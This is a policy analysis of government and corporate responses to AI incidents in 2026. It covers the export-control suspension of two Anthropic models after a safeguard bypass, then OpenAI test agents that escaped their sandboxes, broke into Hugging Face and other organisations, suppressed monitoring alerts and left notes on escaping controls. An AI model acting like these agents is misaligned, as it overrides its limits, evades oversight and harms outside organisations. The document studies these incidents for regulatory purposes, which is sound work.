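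The 90 minutes more likely ran from the earlier call than from the letter, although some accounts, including The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, count from the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic also said the demand was made on that call, and the company has written that the letter took effect immediately. So the 90 minutes applied to a request with no evident legal force, which Anthropic did not meet. The legal order then allowed no time, and the company needed more than four hours to carry it out.

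Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access anywhere, "until further notice". Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. The order applied even to allied governments. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

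The letter cited two export control provisions, one covering emerging technologies essential to national security and the other covering items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was open to challenge. Customers use these models remotely, without receiving a copy, and the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

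No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn it, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A suspension of under three weeks may always end before a judge can rule on it, so the government could use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful.

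### The government's case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic's own conduct gave this concern some basis. In April it had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations because the model could find security flaws. If users of the public Fable 5 could bypass its safeguards and use the same abilities, restricting Mythos would achieve little.

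David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's lead on AI, argued on X the day after the order that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had declined, and that the government had then issued the order "reluctantly".

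Anthropic's response to the flaw seems to have mattered as much as the flaw itself. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's reporting that officials described export controls as a last resort after hours of "begging". Officials told Fox Business that the company had been reckless, and several of the outlet's sources said the government had presented the launch as the first test of the June executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both sides spoke anonymously about private calls.

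According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with access to Mythos had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had withdrawn that company's access without needing the threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that suspicions about a China-linked group partly motivated the June order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised the matter when discussing the bypass.

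If that account is right, worry about who was using Mythos abroad would explain two odd features of the order. It covered Mythos 5 even though the bypass concerned Fable 5, and it restricted foreigners rather than requiring a repair.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Export licence applications go through such a review, but he said letters of this kind did not require one.

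### The objections

Anthropic mainly objected that the flaw was minor. On the day of the order, it wrote that the software vulnerabilities in the demonstration it saw were simple and already known. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) later reported, citing a company source, that the vulnerabilities had also been patched. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

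Anthropic also reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had obtained code for exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce an equivalent.

These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, which was the government's real concern. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government published no evaluation that would let outsiders decide between these claims. Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

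The objection that officials gave no reasons is partly right. Lutnick named a type of risk, the diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence. But Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. The letter also did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. By contrast, the regulator listed each failure and its date in the select agent letter of March 2021.

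Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House put the omissions to Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their 12 questions would serve as a checklist for anyone drafting a suspension order. They asked, among other things:

- what technical evaluation supported the finding of risk, and who had prepared it;
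- whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them to the same standard;
- when officials first raised their concern, and whether they gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem;
- what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide.

A regulator may have to stop a service before it can prove the danger, so a failure to give reasons is easier to excuse in the first days of an emergency. The government had good reason to take Amazon's warning seriously, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it. Keeping the order in force for 18 days without publishing the finding behind it is much harder to justify.

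Critics also questioned the government's motives. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's hostility to Anthropic when he questioned whether the order reflected objective security concerns. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth strengthened that suspicion by presenting the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. The order also did not apply to OpenAI. An administration official said rival models had not reached Mythos's level of danger, but outsiders could not check this because no test results had been published.

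Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose because it cut off allies just when they were meant to be using the model for cyber defence. Japan Today reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, said officials should not make such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should be done under a statute and through a process "grounded in technical facts".

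### How the models came back

Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence. The conditions for ending the restriction came from two other statements, neither of which bound the Commerce Department. Sacks wrote on X that the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, and a US official told the Financial Times that a fix could resolve the matter.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June and talked with them almost daily. The department led the technical talks, and the National Security Agency, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, negotiated with Lutnick while Amodei kept largely out of the talks. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that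 this had reduced friction.

On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for use by a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and by Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

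He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. His letter recorded three undertakings by the company, as Thomas and colleagues reported:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to work diligently with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to inform the government of any malicious activity.

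The department could impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first ground could apply even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. The commitments are vague and have no deadlines, so Anthropic and the department could easily disagree about whether the company had worked "diligently". In a public post that Gold quotes, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no US law requires such approval.

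Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and put its success rate against the reported technique at more than 99%. That figure shows that Anthropic fixed the fault that had led to the order, but not how well the classifier handles techniques that nobody has reported yet. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The change made the product worse for some customers, because harmless requests are now blocked more often during ordinary programming.

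According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is known to have obtained such an outside check before unblocking Grok. But CAISI belongs to the department that had issued the order and was negotiating its end. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, its view supports Anthropic's claim that the original flaw was small.

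No test could have shown that Fable 5 was completely secure. Anthropic had warned at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to such techniques, so a regulator that demanded immunity would never have lifted the order. A regulator instead needs a way to tell a small flaw from a dangerous one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Such a scale would have focused the June dispute on the first two criteria, but a regulator should be wary of letting developers set the threshold for their own suspension.

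Anthropic also made more specific promises than those in Lutnick's letter. It said it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the government's testers, notify officials quickly of significant bypasses and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic published these as its own commitments, so it is unclear whether breaking one would be grounds for restoring the controls.

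The government announced no fine. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the settlement largely returned the market to where it had been before the order. But the company now knew that the government could shut off its best products within an afternoon, and so did other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. One person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's shutoff power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI.

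### What made each order narrow or broad

| Service | What the order stopped | What it left alone | Length of the stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Driverless cars in California | Cars with a safety driver; other states | More than 13 months, until the business closed | $2,112,500 from three other bodies |
| ChatGPT | Processing the data of people in Italy | Users elsewhere | 28 days | €15 million, later annulled |
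| Grok | Access from Indonesia and from Malaysia | Users elsewhere | 22 days and 12 days | None announced on return |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access by foreign nationals anywhere | American users, in law | 18 days; 14 for approved Mythos 5 users | None announced |

The law each authority used limited what its order could restrict. The DMV issues separate permits for driverless cars and for cars with a safety driver, so it could suspend driverless operation and still allow driving with a safety driver. A data protection authority can restrict the use of its residents' data, and a telecoms regulator can block a website. Export controls distinguish between Americans and foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the flaw in Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one.

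How far an order reaches in practice also depends on whether the company can separate what the order covers from what it doesn't. Cruise could put drivers back in its cars. OpenAI could block Italy because an internet address usually reveals a user's country, but it doesn't reveal nationality, so the order to Anthropic cut off every American user even though it exempted them. Anthropic would have needed only a few minutes to explain this problem. A regulator can avoid it by asking the company, before signing an order, how it would carry the order out and how long that would take.

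The DMV's order against Cruise fitted the hazard best because it stopped exactly the activity that caused the danger, cars driving without a human. Indonesia and Malaysia could not remove Grok's image tools from outside, so they blocked the whole chatbot. In the Fable case, the government could have asked Anthropic to turn off only the model's help with cybersecurity for a few weeks. This might have been feasible because Fable 5 already passed some cybersecurity requests to an older model, but a bypass that defeated the existing classifiers could have defeated a wider block too.

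Mythos 5 returned to service before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards and greater potential for harm. The government could attach a list of the organisations that would use Mythos 5 to a letter, but it had no such list for the users of a public chatbot. A developer that knows who its customers are can therefore propose to a regulator that service resume for some of them, but it has to set up identity checks before an incident.

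## OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach: a voluntary pause and a state lawsuit

The US government cut off Claude Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's warning. It gave no such order to OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to restart, and no state sued over the breach until November 2026.

### The breach and its discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. They left their test environment and searched for the answers at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and the agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days.

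The design of the test was partly to blame. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the breach. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

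OpenAI had already stopped and restarted its cybersecurity tests once that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. In late May another team had seen agents going online. But the managers handling the July outage did not know that agents were using the service to exchange messages, and they repaired it without realising that they had a containment problem.

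A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start halting the tests. It connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. The California Attorney General's Office gives a different account in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, writing that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. This difference bears on whether OpenAI's own monitoring worked at all. Even by OpenAI's dates, the agents had been back online for 11 days before the alert and had spent the last six attacking OpenAI's internal networks.

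OpenAI had a better monitoring system but had not applied it to these tests. In much of its other work, automated monitors read the reasoning that models write down as they go. OpenAI later found that the current version of this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This candid admission helps California argue that the breach was foreseeable.

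### Five stops, all decided by OpenAI

OpenAI made every decision to stop or restart in the table. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. Inference means running a model to get its output.

| Stop | Work that OpenAI stopped | Restart | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Cybersecurity tests | By 8 July | A rebuilt software service, with exposed credentials removed |
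| From 19 July | ExploitGym tests, then frontier inference in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Case by case | Stricter isolation of each piece of work |
| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | By 18 August | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| In force by 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests to check model behaviour and safeguards |
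| 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | 1 October | No internet access, patched software, better monitoring and shutdown systems |

OpenAI's stop in July was probably more important for this hazard than the two-week pause, which attracted most of the attention. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two-week pause as applying to models "intended for deployment". The model behind most of the breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the terms of the pause did not cover models like it. The July stop did cover them, and OpenAI also quarantined the research model's weights.

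The August measures were only partly a response to the breach. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the company's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the two-week pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but that much of the work on Astra was still suspended. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

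OpenAI said it was holding back its largest run until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI started it two days later. Outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had met a standard set in advance.

As part of its repairs, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other internal networks. It also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Detectors now monitor a model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated checks. OpenAI estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the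 most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

### The escape of 20 September

News reports gave different dates for the next incident. OpenAI said in an October statement, quoted by ANI, that the restart came on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the same day that California says the escape happened.

An internal research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to International Business Times UK, California alleges that an agent contacted an outside chatbot during a training run, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes. The run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

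If those times are right, OpenAI had cut its detection time from 11 days in July to a few minutes. Its ability to act on an alert had improved less. If this alert was one of the most serious kind, staff overran the 30-minute limit by about an hour and a half. OpenAI had written in August that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, so it evidently knew about the gap. Because an early warning does little good if the agent keeps running, a regulator reviewing such a system should time both the detection and the response.

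During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from their sandboxes (isolated test environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had set up wrongly. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses, so the exercise also benefited people outside OpenAI.

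OpenAI said that in these tests it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take skill to exploit or routes that the monitors would notice, so the assurance depends heavily on the monitors.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. Early in October OpenAI had reported that agents it used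 internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which California later pointed out in its lawsuit. AFP adds that OpenAI's own research from 2025 found that models could learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning when they knew someone was reading it.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, which was too late for anyone outside the company to ask for the fixes to be checked first.

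### What the states demanded

In a letter dated 3 August, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These included records of any earlier intrusions, staff concerns about safeguards, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls. The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise OpenAI if it failed to keep the material, and demanded that the company protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

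At the end of the letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to "cease and desist" from all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it could run them responsibly. This was the closest OpenAI came to a suspension. The request rightly targeted the activity that had caused the breach, but it had no legal force, and the attorneys general did not explain what OpenAI would have to show or to whom.

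OpenAI uses these tests to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. If the company had halted them for long but kept releasing models, it would have known less about those models' dangers. Its statement of 18 August did not mention the letter, and described strict new controls for cybersecurity work rather than an end to it.

State attorneys general then began issuing subpoenas. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September. His office says it served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, but International Business Times UK dates it to October. The state's complaint refers to "subpoenas", so there may have been one in each month.

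California alleges that OpenAI answered its questions with public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing the investigation and withholding details of the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had no registration for the state to suspend, so California had to go to court, where it can at least ask a judge to order the company to produce documents.

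### California's case

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on two claims. The suit was the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. It also objects to agents entering other organisations' systems without permission. The deception argument suits this law because the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what the company later admitted about its tests. To show more than carelessness, California will need internal records to prove that OpenAI knew the assurances were false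 when it made them.

The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objected that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This claim addresses the danger itself and doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised anyone. But the state has to persuade a judge that a series of break-ins at particular organisations amounts to a danger to the public at large.

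By the time of the suit, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but had admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state. Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face breach "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which goes further than the admission because an agent can escape its operator's control without attacking anyone. Nobody has confirmed 80 attacks. The cases California describes include the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own systems.

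The gap between 27 and more than 80 is awkward for OpenAI, whatever the other incidents turn out to be. In its incident disclosure framework, published on 16 September, the company had promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If the remaining incidents were trivial, OpenAI could answer much of the state's complaint by publishing short descriptions of them.

California wants:

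- an injunction requiring OpenAI to obey the law and to develop and test its models safely;
- an order to end the alleged nuisance;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the practices at issue;
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation.

The penalty could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The profits will be hard to calculate, because a safety test earns nothing by itself and the models it helps develop earn money for many other reasons.

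The injunction is probably the most valuable remedy. Injunctions are meant to prevent future harm, and OpenAI can plausibly argue that it has already built the monitoring and isolated environments the state wants. California's best response is that the September escape happened after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards. Those safeguards are also voluntary, so OpenAI can drop them if they become expensive. If a court ordered them, OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt by dropping them.

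### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

The first page of the complaint names two laws, neither of which is SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes. Bonta's reasons for not making it a separate claim have to be inferred, but the text of SB 53 suggests several.

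The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it probably falls outside SB 53's loss-of-control provision. The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which looks closer to the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies. But those frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, so the state would have to connect a test that went wrong to harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic. SB 53 also allows injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, so Bonta could not use it to get the court-ordered safeguards he most wants.

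OpenAI had also shown that it would contest such a claim. When a watchdog group accused it in February of breaking SB 53 with a model release, the company disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A prosecutor who wants to move quickly has good reason to prefer two old laws that courts have interpreted many times to a new one under which the case might fail on a definition. The drawback is that the case may leave SB 53 untested. If California's legislators want the law to cover the next breach of this kind, they will have to remove the requirement of death or injury.

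### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that the suit singled the company out. He also said OpenAI had made an extensive effort to understand and correct its models' behaviour, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a widespread practice can still be dangerous, and pointing to other developers does little to answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

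OpenAI's claim to be transparent is stronger than California acknowledges. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents' behaviour and publish their own report on 26 August, although no American law clearly required it to commission that investigation. It has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But Pusateri's reply did not address the specific allegation about the subpoenas, and OpenAI's openness about a widely known incident does not show that it has been open about other matters.

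The case was at a very early stage in late November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations, and there was no report of a ruling or settlement by then. The Federal Trade Commission's separate investigation of the leading laboratories had not led to an order against OpenAI either. Eight other states had sued the company in October, but over ChatGPT's effects on its users rather than escaped agents.

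### The Medicare files in Australia

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents also opened files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, in September, and the incident then came up at a parliamentary hearing. California also cites the incident, alleging that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

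The delay looks worse when compared with OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face within two days of its first alert and published a full account of that breach on 26 August, when Australia still had not heard about the Medicare files. Whether OpenAI was slow to report or slow to find out depends on when it found the June logs in its review of past activity. An Australian investigator should establish that date first because, as with the Philadelphia tip, a stricter reporting deadline would have helped only if the company already knew.

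Australia was also in a weaker position than California. A parliamentary hearing can embarrass a company and put facts on the record, but it cannot stop tests on servers in another country. Blocking a service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok, would have been pointless because the agents came from OpenAI's internal research, not a product Australians were using. A government in this position depends on the developer to tell it what happened, and on authorities in the developer's country to make the testing safer.

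### What a regulator's order would have added

OpenAI could halt its tests faster than any authority could have ordered it to. It began on the day of the July alert, two days before it told the public that its agents were responsible. Its engineers also knew which machines and models were involved, and an official drafting an order that week would have needed that information from OpenAI.

The restarts are much harder to defend. The cybersecurity tests resumed in early July, and the agents were online again by 8 July. The next known escape, in September, came 23 days after OpenAI started its largest training run, although the model involved may have had nothing to do with that run. Each time, OpenAI's own staff judged the repairs while the company was losing money and time because the work was stopped. OpenAI acknowledged that its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier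 research". Its engineers twice overestimated what their repairs would do, though nothing suggests that they were insincere.

An order would have helped most at this point, because it could have required an outside check before the restart. Qualified checkers were already available, since METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's systems and found weaknesses. Asking them to confirm the patches before 1 October might have prolonged the pause, perhaps by weeks if they found new faults, but that delay seems reasonable after two escapes.

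A regulator would also have based the scope of the stop on the hazard. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to models it planned to sell, while unreleased research models caused most of the trouble in both July and September. An order could have covered every model able to run code with reduced safeguards, whether or not OpenAI planned to sell it. The order would also have been public, so OpenAI could not have waited three weeks to announce that it had resumed frontier training.

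A badly drafted order could have done harm. A blanket ban on running frontier models would have stopped the safety and alignment research needed to fix them, which OpenAI moved to the new secure environments first. The Texas A&M suspension lasted at least eight months, partly because the university had to wait for inspectors. A regulator with too few technical staff could easily cause a similar delay at an AI developer, giving the company a strong incentive to argue that its next incident was too minor to report.

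## Setting and negotiating the penalty

By late November 2026 OpenAI had paid no penalty for the Hugging Face breach, and California's suit left open how much it might eventually pay. A civil penalty depends first on the maximum for one violation and the number of violations. Officials then adjust the result for how badly the organisation behaved, and the two sides usually negotiate the final amount. The inspector general of the US health department has set penalties for select agent laboratories this way since at least 2004 and publishes short notices of its settlements, so the laboratory cases show most clearly what penalties the method produces.

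### The maximum and the count

The current maximum civil penalties for a select agent violation are $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for any other person, according to eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. The regulation on select agent penalties, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives limits of $250,000 and $500,000 "for each individual violation", and CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance* repeats those figures. They are out of date because Congress requires agencies to raise civil penalties with inflation.

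The health department's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (HHS, 2026) introduced these ceilings in January 2026, a year late. They apply to violations since 2 November 2015. They will not rise again this year. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index.

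The number of violations usually matters more than the maximum penalty for each one, and the regulation doesn't say how to count them. Suppose a scientist lets an unapproved colleague into a laboratory on ten days. The employer faces a maximum penalty of $870,549 if that counts as one violation, or $8.7 million if it counts as ten. Missing entries in the access log could add further violations.

Congress has dealt with this problem more carefully elsewhere in health law. A drug company that ignores a written notice about a medicine's safety plan can be fined up to $377,701 for the first 30 days. That maximum doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1,510,803, and the total in one proceeding cannot exceed about $15.1 million. A company that disobeys an order to recall a dangerous biological product can be fined up to $286,184 a day. The entry for select agents has neither a daily rate nor an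 overall cap. A daily rate would suit AI incidents well because it gives a company a reason to stop a misbehaving agent quickly, and the court would not have to hear arguments about how to count the agent's actions.

### From the maximum to a sum

The inspector general weighs the circumstances of the violation, the organisation's knowledge and its past record. In select agent cases, FindLaw's *Determinations regarding the amount of penalties* gives three further aggravating circumstances:

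- the Responsible Official took part in the violation, knew of it or should have known of it;
- the violation helped to expose somebody, to give an unauthorised person access or to let an agent leave the site;
- inspectors had already found the same fault, or a very similar one.

Under the general rule on penalties (available on FindLaw), a single aggravating circumstance can justify a penalty at or near the maximum, even when there are mitigating circumstances. One aggravating circumstance, knowledge of the violation, is easy to prove because the Responsible Official's job is to know about violations.

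Mitigation is harder to earn, because prompt repairs count only if the organisation also disclosed the violation to the inspector general through a formal self-disclosure procedure and cooperated fully. Reporting a release to the CDC, as the law requires, does not automatically earn a laboratory credit with the inspector general, who sets the penalty, so the laboratory's director should notify both.

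The inspector general considers whether the organisation can afford the penalty only after settling on an amount, and the organisation must supply accounts to prove that it can't. This protects small laboratories. The rule doesn't expressly raise the penalty for a rich offender, whereas California's Unfair Competition Law requires a judge to consider the defendant's assets and net worth, among other factors, which can raise or lower a penalty.

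The penalty should at least cover the government's losses and costs, including the cost of the investigation, and should normally be double that amount. The inspector general can still settle for less, and the published select agent cases have ended in settlements.

### What laboratories have paid

These are some of the settlements other than Texas A&M's.

| Year | Organisation | What the inspector general alleged | Sum |
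|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Minnesota company | Held an agent for 16 months without registering | $12,000 |
| 2005 | Maryland institute | Sent live spores to an unregistered laboratory that had asked for dead cells | $150,000 |
| 2006 | South Carolina university | Inadequate safety and security plans, poor records | $50,000 |
| 2007 | California laboratory | Agent escaped from vials during shipment; an unauthorised person had packed them | $450,000 |
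| 2009 | Wisconsin university | Ran restricted experiments without approval, then disclosed them | $40,000 |
| 2009 | Missouri company | Three unauthorised transfers; inaccurate documents sent to the CDC | $110,000 |
| 2014 | Arizona university | Inaccurate inventory, inadequate containment | $165,000 |
| 2014 | Florida laboratory | Inaccurate inventory; did not report a missing agent | $50,000 |
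| 2017 | Michigan laboratory | Gave access to a person whom the law barred | $55,000 |
| 2017 | Utah laboratory | Gave access to a person whom the law barred | $250,000 |
| 2018 | Florida company | Sent a toxin to an unregistered body | $100,000 |
| 2022 | Wisconsin laboratory | Gave access to two people without current approval | $30,000 |

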